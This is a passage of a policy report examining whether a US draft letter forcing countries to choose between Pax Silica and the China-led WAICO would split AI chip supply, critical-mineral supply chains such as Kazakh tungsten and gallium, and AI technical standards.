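Without a letter, BIS would judge the application on existing grounds. Officials would ask who owned the company, who rented its processors and how well it guarded the site. If Chinese customers together rented the equivalent of 500 H200s, they would remain below the November threshold, but 1,000 would exceed it and the supplier would need a licence for that reason too. Officials could see the Huawei switches as a security risk and ask the company to replace them, but the switches would not automatically block the sale.

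Under symbolic exclusion, the company could apply for the same licence. It would lose the concierge service and perhaps some investors, and lenders worried about later restrictions might charge more to finance the expansion.

Under linkage, the result would depend on which condition Washington chose. If BIS refused licences to WAICO members, replacing the switches would not help the company, because only the government could leave WAICO. If BIS instead required the removal of Chinese equipment, the company could buy new switches and proceed.

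The first 2,000 processors would keep working in either case, but the company might need permission to replace or resell them. It could rent from an American cloud company if the current exemption for US companies remained in place. It could also buy Chinese processors, but it would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips and find a supplier with enough to sell.

### Evidence for and against a split

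Chinese experts gave the bluntest warnings after Reuters reported the draft. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies said Washington was drawing a "digital curtain" through the global market. Hu Qimu, of a Chinese forum on the digital economy, said the American approach would significantly raise supply-chain costs. Qi and Yin (2026) quoted both in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Neither expert gave figures, and the newspaper has an interest in presenting the demand as harmful.

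Elcano expected a less complete division. It argued that the United States would treat some countries as allies, which would help build the most advanced technology, and others as clients, which could buy the products on American terms. It also expected the United States to keep selling older chips widely, even to China, to help pay for the next generation.

The H200 trade initially supported that view. The H200 is a powerful Nvidia processor, though no longer the company's best. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and Washington later cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy it. But deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

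Deliveries then rose and stopped again. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

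Beijing's import restrictions are the most likely cause of a split. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle was Chinese approval. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be about a sixth of the number in storage.

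Beijing, as well as Washington, can split the supply of AI chips. China is restricting imports of American AI chips to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though its companies need more computing power. A softer American letter, or none at all, would not change that policy.

Memory chips offer some evidence in the other direction. AI data centres have bought so much memory that prices have soared for everyone else. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple was testing memory from two Chinese makers, CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies, for possible use in devices sold in China. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, would not confirm the tests but said the company had "to look at all options". The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration did not want Apple to buy Chinese memory.

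Apple's tests of Chinese memory chips show that a shortage can push even a leading American company towards Chinese suppliers. But they are weak evidence about AI processors, because ordinary memory for phones and computers is easier to make than the high-bandwidth memory AI processors use. Apple was also considering the chips only for the Chinese market, so the purchases could be consistent with a divided supply chain.

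A full split would also require China to supply the countries that lost American chips, and it is uncertain how many chips China could export. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Production has probably grown since, but the H200s stored in Hong Kong alone are three times Kessler's 2025 figure.

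Chinese chipmakers would also have to choose between foreign buyers and customers at home who are short of computing power. Beijing could still, for political reasons, send a friendly government a few thousand processors, enough for a national data centre. Supplying all of WAICO's larger economies would be much harder. Elcano expected non-aligned countries to eventually buy Chinese hardware and adapt to it, but that could take years for the most powerful AI systems.

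### What was already divided, and what the letter would add

The division is deepest in the tools for making advanced chips. According to Elcano, American pressure led ASML to stop selling its advanced lithography machines to China, and South Korean companies to restrict memory sales and upgrades to their Chinese factories. The United States has also controlled exports of the best AI processors to China since 2022. All these measures predate Pax Silica.

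Packaging and ordinary memory remain much less divided. Malaysia and Vietnam package chips for companies on both sides, and WAICO membership has not stopped them. The November rule kept a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. That exception should protect at least some of this work.

The draft letter mainly concerns the last step in the supply chain, the sale of finished processors to countries that are neither China nor close US allies. In late 2026 these countries could still buy from both the US and China, although new licence rules had made American chips harder for some of them to get. If the US tied chip sales to a country's choice between Pax Silica and WAICO, a data centre with acceptable customers and good security could still be refused chips because of its government's foreign policy.

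Elcano thought new restrictions on outside countries were becoming less likely because large American technology companies would resist losing markets. The November rule counts against that prediction, although its exemption for US companies suggests that their interests still influence policy. These companies would probably seek the same exemption under linkage. If they got it, a country that stayed in WAICO might still be able to use American processors, but only by renting them from American companies.

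Pax Silica membership could also matter more in a crisis. Elcano expected the United States to supply its allies before its clients if a crisis such as a conflict over Taiwan disrupted supplies. No published US rule gives members that priority, but an excluded country could have to wait behind them for chips even if licensing never changed.

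## Would the supply of critical minerals split in two?

The supply of critical minerals, which are those that industry needs and whose supply is easily disrupted, is unlikely to split cleanly in two for several years, because countries outside China refine too little to meet their own needs. China already uses export licences to control who gets several of these minerals, and in spring 2026 European buyers were paying about five times the Chinese price for gallium. The draft letter would not change those licences. It matters most for Kazakhstan, where companies from both sides are developing tungsten mines.

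### Why refining is the bottleneck

A mine produces ore, which a nearby plant crushes and separates into a richer concentrate. Refining turns the concentrate into a metal or chemical pure enough for factories. Chips can require material with only a few parts per million of impurities. A country can have plenty of ore and still send all of it abroad for refining.

China's advantage lies more in processing than in reserves. The US Geological Survey's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) ranks China first in output of 39 minerals but puts its shares of world reserves much lower.

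The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that, excluding rare earths, the top refining country for each mineral supplied an average of 72% of world output in 2025, up from 70% in 2023. New refineries outside the dominant country cost 20% to 150% more to build, sometimes more, and about 50% more to run. They also have trouble buying equipment. Refining gallium to the highest purity, for example, depends on one or two specialised suppliers.

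Some of these minerals are by-products, so their supply responds slowly to prices. Gallium comes mainly from plants that process aluminium ore or zinc, and germanium from zinc and coal. A higher gallium price adds little supply unless an aluminium company installs the equipment to recover the metal.

The table gives China's share of four minerals or mineral groups. The gallium figure comes from Schnebele (2026), *Gallium*, and the tungsten figure is calculated from estimates in Saloum (2026), *Tungsten*. Both authors work for the US Geological Survey. The rare-earth shares come from the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. For germanium, the refining figure is a World Economic Forum estimate reported by Business Standard (2025), and the production figure is an earlier Geological Survey estimate.

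| Mineral | China's share of world supply | Use in chips or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary production | Radio and power chips, lasers |
| Germanium | About 60% of production, over 75% of refining capacity | High-performance optical fibre |
| Tungsten | 79% of mining | Metal layers inside processors and memory |
| Rare earths for magnets | About 60% of mining, over 90% of refining, almost 95% of finished magnets | Magnets in hard drives and cooling fans |

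The United States consumed about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, while China produced about 900. Because these quantities are small, a single new plant can significantly increase American supply, which is not true of bulk metals such as copper.

### How China's export licences work

A Chinese company that wants to export a controlled mineral must apply to the Ministry of Commerce, which checks the foreign buyer and the intended use. The ministry can approve the shipment, refuse it or take its time. Beijing extended the system in steps, most of which Zumwalt-Forbes (2026), in *Limiting Adversarial Capital in Critical Minerals Supply Chains*, lists:

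- In 2023, it required licences for gallium, germanium and graphite.
- In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.
- In February 2025, it added tungsten, indium and three other metals to the licensing system.
- In April 2025, it added seven rare earths, including two that high-performance magnets need.
- In October 2025, it announced controls on five more rare earths, and on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths.

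The April controls forced some carmakers to cut or temporarily stop production, according to the IEA. The October rules would also have covered goods made outside China, much as US rules cover chips made in Taiwan. The IEA estimated that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk.

In November 2025, after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, Beijing suspended the October rules and the ban on sales to the United States until November 2026. It later extended both suspensions by only two months. The October rules are now on hold until 10 January 2027, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The ban on sales is suspended until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

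Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said the second extension roughly matched the timing of the US–China trade truce. Zhou Mi, a Chinese government researcher, called it a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But a refinery takes years to pay for itself, so investors can infer very little about future prices from two months of relief.

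Much of China's export control system was never suspended. China still bans sales of these goods to US military users, and its April 2025 licence requirements for seven rare earths remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), an unsigned newsletter article. Neither suspension covers tungsten.

Beijing can also cut off individual companies. On 24 July 2026, one day after the EU imposed sanctions on 14 Chinese and Hong Kong businesses over Russia's war in Ukraine, China banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to 14 European companies. Abrams, Rathbone and colleagues (2026) note in *China Imposes Export Bans on European Companies in Retaliation Against EU Sanctions* that the ban also forbids people outside China to pass Chinese-origin goods to those companies. If a government endorsed the American demand, Beijing could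 likewise ban exports to some of that country's companies rather than to the whole country.

None of these measures favours WAICO members. Most of them predate the organisation, and the July ban was about Russia. Beijing could still quietly approve licences faster for WAICO members.

China's ban on gallium exports to the United States raised the price for American buyers but did not cut off their supply. The ban was in force for most of 2025, yet Schnebele estimates that US imports of gallium metal more than doubled that year, at a price about 30% higher. The main suppliers in earlier years included Canada, Japan and Germany, which mine or extract little or no gallium, so some of the metal was probably recycled scrap or Chinese gallium that had passed through a third country.

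### New supply outside China

Four projects show how far the alternatives have come. Only the South Korean mine was producing in late 2026.

| Project | Mineral | Planned annual output | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangdong, South Korea | Tungsten | About 2,300 tonnes of concentrate | First phase completed in March 2026 |
| Severny Katpar, Kazakhstan | Tungsten | 12,000 tonnes mined, 9,300 tonnes of refined product | Feasibility study under way |
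| Pavlodar, Kazakhstan | Gallium | 15 tonnes | Delayed until 2027 |
| Agios Nikolaos, Greece | Gallium | 50 tonnes by 2028 | Under construction, due to start in 2027 |

Industrial Info reported Sangdong's output as 2,300 tonnes of concentrate. At the usual grade, that contains about 1,200 tonnes of tungsten, or less than 2% of what the world mined in 2025.

On current plans, Severny Katpar would be ten times as big. The American-backed company Cove Kaz Capital Group is developing the project's two deposits with Kazakhstan's state mining company, Tau-Ken Samruk, and expects them to produce about 15% of current world tungsten output. Chambers' *Mining 2026* (2026) puts the expected cost at about $1.1 billion. *Cove Kaz Capital to start site work at Kazakhstan's Severniy Katpar* (Mishra, 2026) reported that site preparation was due to begin in July 2026 and drilling in August. The company chose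 engineers for the feasibility study in August (International Mining, 2026). The investment research company Edison estimates that new tungsten mines take five to seven years to develop, so Severny Katpar may not produce much before the early 2030s.

The planned refinery looks too small for the mine. Caspian Post's *Tau-Ken Samruk and Cove Capital to Launch High-Value Tungsten Production in Kazakhstan* gives its capacity as 9,300 tonnes, but that figure is for ammonium paratungstate, which is about 70% tungsten. That is roughly 6,500 tonnes of metal, a little over half of the planned mine output. Unless the partners enlarge the refinery, the remaining concentrate would have to go elsewhere, and China has the most experience in refining it.

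The gallium projects are smaller but closer to production. In December 2025, the mining company Eurasian Resources Group (ERG) signed a long-term contract to supply a Mitsubishi subsidiary with gallium from Pavlodar, and planned to start in the third quarter of 2026 (Reuters' *ERG signs long-term gallium supply deal with Mitsubishi* (2025)). On 19 November 2026, ERG told Kazakhstan's prime minister that it expected to start in 2027, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *От автомобильных дисков до галлия*, a Kazakh news report in Russian. The plant's 15 tonnes would be less than 2% of Chinese output but nearly four-fifths of American consumption.

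Governments have set up two groups to coordinate such projects. South Korea chairs the first, FORGE, which succeeded the Minerals Security Partnership. Zumwalt-Forbes lists its participants as the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Estonia, Finland, India, Norway and Sweden, but not Kazakhstan. The G7 leaders created the second, the Critical Minerals Resilience and Production Alliance, at their summit in Évian on 17 June 2026. Its members will share information on supply chains, rehearse emergencies and test joint stockpiles, beginning with lithium and nickel. Those are battery metals, so the first stockpiles would not help a chip factory that ran short of tungsten or gallium.

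The G7 leaders welcomed about €64 billion of mineral projects at the summit, but announced sums don't reliably predict future supply. The IEA found that public finance commitments in advanced economies reached about $65 billion in 2025 but that actual payments were much lower, and total investment in critical minerals fell by 9% that year.

The IEA expects planned rare-earth mines outside China, the leading producer, to be able to supply nearly 50,000 tonnes a year by 2035. Planned refineries outside China could handle less than 40,000 tonnes, and plants for rare-earth metals, alloys and magnets only about 18,000. Much of the ore from new mines might therefore still end up in Chinese factories.

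The planned refineries are mainly in the United States and Malaysia, and Malaysia is a founding member of WAICO. Vietnam, which joined WAICO in July, has the largest tungsten operation outside China. The non-Chinese mineral supply therefore depends partly on WAICO countries. Excluding them from Pax Silica would not stop American companies from buying their minerals, but a wider rule against dealing with WAICO members would make it harder to reduce dependence on China.

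### From a Kazakh mine to a chip factory

The Boguty tungsten mine in south-eastern Kazakhstan shows where the dependence on China lies. Its owner, the Hong Kong company Jiaxin International, began commercial production in April 2025. In one reporting period, it mined about one million tonnes of ore, which yielded 1,521 tonnes of concentrate containing 783 tonnes of tungsten trioxide. The table scales those figures down to 1,000 tonnes of ore. The amounts for the stages after the concentrate are calculated assuming no losses.

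| Step | Quantity | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ore | 1,000 tonnes | Boguty |
| Concentrate | 1.5 tonnes | Boguty |
| Ammonium paratungstate | 0.9 tonnes | Mostly China, for Boguty's concentrate |
| Tungsten powder | 0.6 tonnes | China, the United States and elsewhere |
| Tungsten hexafluoride gas | 1 tonne | China, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere |

The gas weighs more than the powder because each tungsten atom combines with six fluorine atoms. Chipmakers feed it into a chamber, where it reacts and leaves a thin layer of tungsten on the wafer. EMD Group's product page, *WF6 ─ Tungsten Hexafluoride Megaclass*, lists the gas at 99.9995% purity for both processors and memory chips. The South China Morning Post reported that a slightly less pure grade cost about $251 a kilogram in China in mid-2026, triple the price a year earlier. At that price, the 1,000 tonnes of ore would yield about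 $250,000 worth of gas.

Boguty depends on China most for refining. China had imported 6,900 tonnes of Kazakh concentrate since the mine opened, according to the consultancy Project Blue's *Will developments in China drive tungsten prices to new highs in 2026?*. Boguty produced 5,008 tonnes in 2025, according to Webull's *Jiaxin International publishes 2025 annual report* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because Jiaxin appears to report output at a standard grade while the import figure is gross weight, but they suggest that nearly all of the mine's concentrate went to China. Jiaxin has considered making ammonium paratungstate itself, but this was only at the feasibility stage in April 2026.

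Transport favours China too. Boguty is close to the Chinese border, and Kazakhstan has no ocean port. A shipment to a Japanese or South Korean refinery would normally cross China or Russia, or take a much longer route over the Caspian Sea and through the Caucasus.

Beijing decides whether tungsten refined in China can be exported, so Kazakh ore can become subject to Chinese export controls on its way to a factory in South Korea, even though Kazakhstan and South Korea both belong to Pax Silica. Japanese imports of tungsten from China fell by half in April 2026 compared with 2025, the South China Morning Post found. By then, two Japanese gas makers, Kanto Denka Kogyo and Central Glass, had warned Samsung and another South Korean chipmaker, DB HiTek, that supplies might be disrupted, according to TrendForce (2026).

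Despite the warnings, the gas was still available in July 2026, according to Bazilian, Matisek and Owens in *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*. They were more worried about how slowly chipmakers could replace a supplier, because testing and approving a new one takes 18 to 24 months. Severny Katpar would shorten the dependence on China by refining tungsten in Kazakhstan, but a gas maker outside China would still have to buy that tungsten and get a chipmaker to approve its gas.

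### Could exclusion push Kazakhstan towards China?

The US demand could backfire in Kazakhstan. Pax Silica wants minerals from outside China, Kazakhstan has them, and expelling Kazakhstan would leave China as its obvious partner. The political scientist Zamir Karazhanov, quoted in The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026), thought American pressure on Kazakhstan would fail. He saw the two countries' agreements on developing mineral deposits as a sign of trust and a reason to bargain instead.

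Money also gives Kazakhstan a reason to keep its Chinese ties. Boguty's revenue was HK$2.7 billion (about $350 million) in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue for all of 2025, according to Jiaxin International's *Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). The mine owed about $41 million in extraction tax for those six months, on top of income tax. Severny Katpar will not pay a comparable amount for years.

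Excluding Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would probably not be enough to drive out the American project. Cove Kaz won the deposits in November 2025, more than seven months before Kazakhstan joined, so its agreements do not depend on membership. The greater danger is that lenders would see exclusion as a sign of fading American support and decline to finance a $1.1 billion mine. Project Blue's *US investment firm wins bid to develop Kazakhstan tungsten projects* (2025) reported that the American side had outbid a state-backed Chinese company for the same deposits, so a replacement investor might not be hard to find.

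There is a serious argument for making partners choose. Refining outside China is expensive, and an investor who builds a refinery in Kazakhstan has to worry that Chinese competitors will cut prices as soon as it opens. The investment is much safer if customers have promised not to switch back to the cheaper supply. On this view, a country that belongs to both camps weakens that promise. In June, Alimzhanov (2026) made a milder version of this argument in *Kazakhstan’s Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*, calling the accession an "investment signal". Such a signal may be worth less if the same government joins a Chinese-led group three weeks later.

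Zumwalt-Forbes develops the economic argument furthest. She wants the United States and its allies to create a separate market, with its own higher price, for minerals that no adversary controls. Lenders could then finance new mines and refineries based on that price. She would start with tantalum, a metal used in capacitors, because from January 2027 US defence programmes may not buy it from China or a few other countries.

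But Zumwalt-Forbes would exclude individual companies rather than whole countries, based on whether an adversary can direct a producer's decisions, output or technology. In Kazakhstan, her test could well admit the Severny Katpar mine and reject the Boguty mine. The draft letter would treat the two mines alike, because its only criterion is which organisations the government has joined. Zumwalt-Forbes also warns that allies will not adopt a definition that Washington writes alone.

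The purchase contracts signed so far also suggest that exclusive membership is unnecessary. Mitsubishi's subsidiary agreed to buy Kazakh gallium six months before Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica. In Greece, Metlen has sold about 25% of its planned gallium output to an American technology company and up to 16% to a Japanese chemical company, according to two Semiconductor Today reports, *Greece’s METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement* and the earlier *Greece-based METLEN signs long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*. Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reported that European customers were reluctant to sign. Greece and the EU are both in Pax Silica and neither is in WAICO, but the Greek plant still lacked European companies willing to commit to a price, and a promise to stay out of WAICO would not have brought them in.

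## Would there be two sets of technical standards for AI?

The draft letter alone is unlikely to produce two complete sets of technical standards for AI. A technical standard is an agreed specification or test method that lets products work together or be certified. The United States and China already publish competing documents on AI safety, but they also write international standards in the same committee. Each side is more likely to stop accepting the other's certificates, which would make companies pay for the same tests twice. Products that cannot work together at all are the least likely outcome, because most AI systems exchange text and files over ordinary internet connections.

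### How an AI standard comes about

The main international committee on AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The standards organisations ISO and IEC set it up in 2017, and its members are national standards bodies. Its publications include guides to AI risk management and a method for assessing how well a system classifies things, according to Geneva Internet Platform's *International Organization for Standardization*.

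Suppose Japan's standards body wants a common test for whether a chatbot gives away private data. It submits a proposal, which needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five members must promise to supply experts. Those experts write a draft in a working group, and the national bodies comment on it until the text is agreed. The draft then goes to a wider ballot, where it passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years. Each country has one vote, so neither the United States nor China can block a standard alone.

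Nobody has to follow the published standard, and a national body can adopt it unchanged, alter it or ignore it. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, as a national standard in 2024. ISO does not certify anyone, so a company that wants a certificate hires an independent auditor. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001.

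A standard matters commercially once a law refers to it or a large customer requires certification. A health ministry, for example, might accept bids only from certified suppliers. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. This agreement discourages purely national rules but allows exceptions for security.

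American and Chinese delegates were still working together in 2025 in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. The American National Standards Institute ran its secretariat, and China had long led its working group on computing methods. Nothing Reuters reported from the draft letter concerns ISO or IEC, and it would be hard to argue that SC 42 duplicates Pax Silica, since it was founded eight years earlier. In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, met in Seoul and committed to cooperate on AI standards, according to ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*.

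Both governments have also planned to compete inside these bodies, which makes a walkout less likely. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international organisations that set standards. The 2024 *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, from China's industry ministry (MIIT), set a target of helping to write more than 20 international AI standards by 2026, alongside more than 50 new national and industry standards.

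Chinese work on standards still involves some foreign participants. In November 2025 a working group of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, published a report on the development of AI standards worldwide. Contributors included Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu, but also ITU staff, the Chinese arms of Nokia and the German testing company TÜV SÜD, and the EU-backed standards expert project in China. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group founded in the United States, also contributed.

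### What WAICO could do about standards

Accounts of the WAICO agreement differ on how much it covers standards. The clearest statement comes from RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards and ensuring that systems can work together (interoperability) among WAICO's main functions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions neither in its summary of the agreement, and standards are not among the three work priorities that SESEC lists.

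Part of the confusion arose because early descriptions of WAICO relied on official summaries and speeches. The founding text was not yet public on 18 July, two days after the ceremony, according to *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026), a blog post by an international lawyer at Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service.

Before WAICO existed, Chinese officials already wanted it to work on standards. In 2025 the senior diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. That November, Xi told leaders of Asia-Pacific economies that he hoped it would support cooperation on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards", according to a Xinhua report republished by Fudan University.

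WAICO does not appear to have issued any standards, though its Council could create a working group on standards without amending the agreement. Harmonising standards could mean several things, only some of which would worry Washington. WAICO could encourage members to adopt ISO texts, which would narrow the division. It could instead translate Chinese national standards and recommend those, or write its own, which would require experts most of its members lack.

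### American tests and the Washington Model

The main American body for AI standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the harm an AI system might do. A Chinese cybersecurity standards committee published a guide on similar subjects, the AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, so the two countries had rival guides well before the draft letter.

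Two sets of standards need not be a serious obstacle. NIST has published comparisons, known as crosswalks, that match parts of its framework to ISO standards. In 2023 it did the same for Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, so a company that has completed either the framework or the toolkit can see what it still has to do for the other. NIST and a Chinese committee could in principle produce a similar comparison, but the obstacle would be political.

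NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder. An executive order of June 2026 created a wider voluntary framework for the most capable models and ruled out compulsory approval. That summer, the government was talking with companies about benchmarks, timelines and who could use new models abroad, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

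In August, however, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had told companies about the framework but had no plans to publish it, which would keep foreign regulators from adopting its test. If Washington used the test results to decide which countries could have a model, they would work like a certificate that only the United States could issue.

Pax Silica itself contributes a plan to check hardware with cryptography, through the cargo project due to begin in Panama. One common method uses a secret key that the manufacturer stores in each chip. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer checks the signature against a public record. A valid signature proves that the chip is genuine, but not who will use it or for what. Nvidia's recent data-centre processors already contain such keys.

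The project has not produced a standard yet. If customs authorities later gave faster clearance only to chips with an American-approved key, Chinese chips would clear more slowly but would still run. Cryptography is already divided in a similar way. US federal agencies must buy encryption products validated against NIST's requirements, while China requires its own approved algorithms in many sensitive systems, so a supplier to both governments needs two sets of approvals.

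The Washington Model is the newest American candidate for an international norm. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who wants other countries to adopt it, gave that name to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as explained in The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Seeks to Take Trump’s AI ‘Washington Model’ Global* (2026). Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies made four commitments:

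- to put controls in place that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- to give the staff who oversee those controls enough power to stop models from hacking or entering systems they should not;
- to have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work;
- to set up a board committee that reviews the audit reports.

The government announced no means of enforcing any of this, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord does leave room for later laws. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its text: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps."

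The accord is too general to be a technical standard. Two auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions, because the commitments as reported include no test, no pass mark and no definition of an adequate control. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they may add more detail. If they do, they could submit it to SC 42 or keep it as an American industry code.

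The Washington Model is less closely tied to Pax Silica than Alekeyev implies by calling it the pact's "normative side". Only Trump and six companies signed the accord, and no other Pax Silica government took part. Little in its four commitments is specifically American, and a WAICO member could copy them all into its own law without breaking any promise to Beijing.

### What division would cost one company

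Standards can divide in three ways, with very different costs. The two sides can publish different requirements, though a company can often meet both with one product. Each side can accept certificates only from its own laboratories and auditors, even where the requirements are the same. Or products can become incompatible, so that no single version can satisfy both sides or connect to both sides' systems.

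Suppose a company in Singapore sells an AI assistant to banks in the United States and China. All the figures here are invented. Testing the product against a shared standard costs $200,000, and the audit and certificate cost $50,000. If China publishes its own standard, the company has to run another $50,000 of tests. If each country also rejects the other's certificates, the company must repeat the shared tests in a second laboratory and pay for a second audit. If one version cannot serve both markets, the company spends another $1 million to build and maintain a second one.

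| Situation | Tests | Audits and certificates | Second version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard, certificate accepted in both countries | $200,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Rival documents, one certificate still accepted | $250,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Rival certificates as well | $450,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $550,000 |
| Incompatible products as well | $450,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,550,000 |

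Selling in only one country under the shared standard would cost $250,000. Adding the second country therefore costs nothing extra in the first row, $50,000 in the second, $300,000 in the third and $1.3 million in the last. If the company expects to earn $500,000 in the second country before these costs, it will accept rival certificates but leave that market if it needs a second version of its product. A large bank technology company would stay in both markets in all four cases. Divided standards thus hurt small exporters most, including those in dual-aligned states that want to sell to both powers.

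Some of these costs already exist. Under a Chinese technical document of February 2024, providers of public chatbots had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable under rules that cover political content as well as safety. No American certificate would meet that requirement. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, including a hidden label in the file's metadata, while many Western companies use a different system, Content Credentials. One file can carry both labels, so this difference is more of a nuisance than a barrier.

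Apple needed a second version of its iPhone AI features for China. It connected iPhones to OpenAI's ChatGPT in other markets, but OpenAI does not offer its service in mainland China. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI for phones sold there. Chinese approval rules and OpenAI's restrictions are the reasons for the two versions, and neither depends on which international group a country has joined.

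Elsewhere, Chinese and American software has been converging. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, let customers send its models requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer could switch by changing a few lines of code. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have supported the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect models with outside tools and data. No government negotiated either arrangement. Chinese companies adopted formats their customers already used and would lose business by dropping them.

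### How the warnings compare with WAPI and TD-SCDMA

Li Yong, the Chinese trade scholar who spoke of a "digital curtain", also told the state-run Global Times that American-led initiatives "may create two separate sets of AI standards, application ecosystems and geopolitical camps", as Qi and Yin reported. He gave no example of a standard that would split, and he blamed only Washington.

China has tried to impose a separate standard before. In 2003 it announced that every Wi-Fi device sold in the country would have to use a Chinese security method called WAPI. The rest of the world used methods from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body. Beijing disclosed WAPI's encryption algorithm to only about two dozen Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them, often a competitor.

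Intel said in March 2004 that it would stop supplying Wi-Fi chips to China when the rule requiring WAPI took effect. Senior US officials also protested, and in April Beijing postponed the rule indefinitely. China then asked ISO and IEC to make WAPI an international standard. In 2006 their national member bodies chose the IEEE method and rejected WAPI.

WAPI had threatened to make products incompatible, but it survived as an extra certification requirement. From 2009, Chinese regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhones that China Unicom sold that year had no Wi-Fi, and a version with both Wi-Fi and WAPI followed in 2010. Phone makers added WAPI, passed the Chinese test and went on using ordinary Wi-Fi nearly everywhere. China published WAPI's once-secret algorithm in 2006, and ISO and IEC accepted it into one of their encryption standards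 in 2021.

This history counts somewhat against Li Yong's prediction. Manufacturers could defeat WAPI because China depended on foreign chips and most countries wanted a single Wi-Fi standard. China now makes many of the AI products other countries want, so a Chinese standard would start with more users. A US rule could also cause a split even if China didn't plan one. But the commercial pressure is the same as in 2004, and a company with customers on both sides will usually support both standards rather than lose the customers on one side.

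Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), argued in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that norms and standards might spread "with infrastructure and model integration rather than through documents". Looking for rival documents may therefore be a mistake, in Blablová's view. WAICO looked to Blablová like an umbrella for projects that China was already running with individual countries. Its training courses and cooperation centres could open the way for Chinese systems, which would bring their own settings, safety tests and assumptions.

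Technical standards are more likely to divide through purchasing than through a WAICO rulebook, given how widely Chinese open-weight models have spread. A ministry that trains its staff on one supplier's tools will tend to write its next contract around them, so standards could divide without a vote. The draft letter could encourage this by discouraging American suppliers from investing in countries that stay in WAICO.

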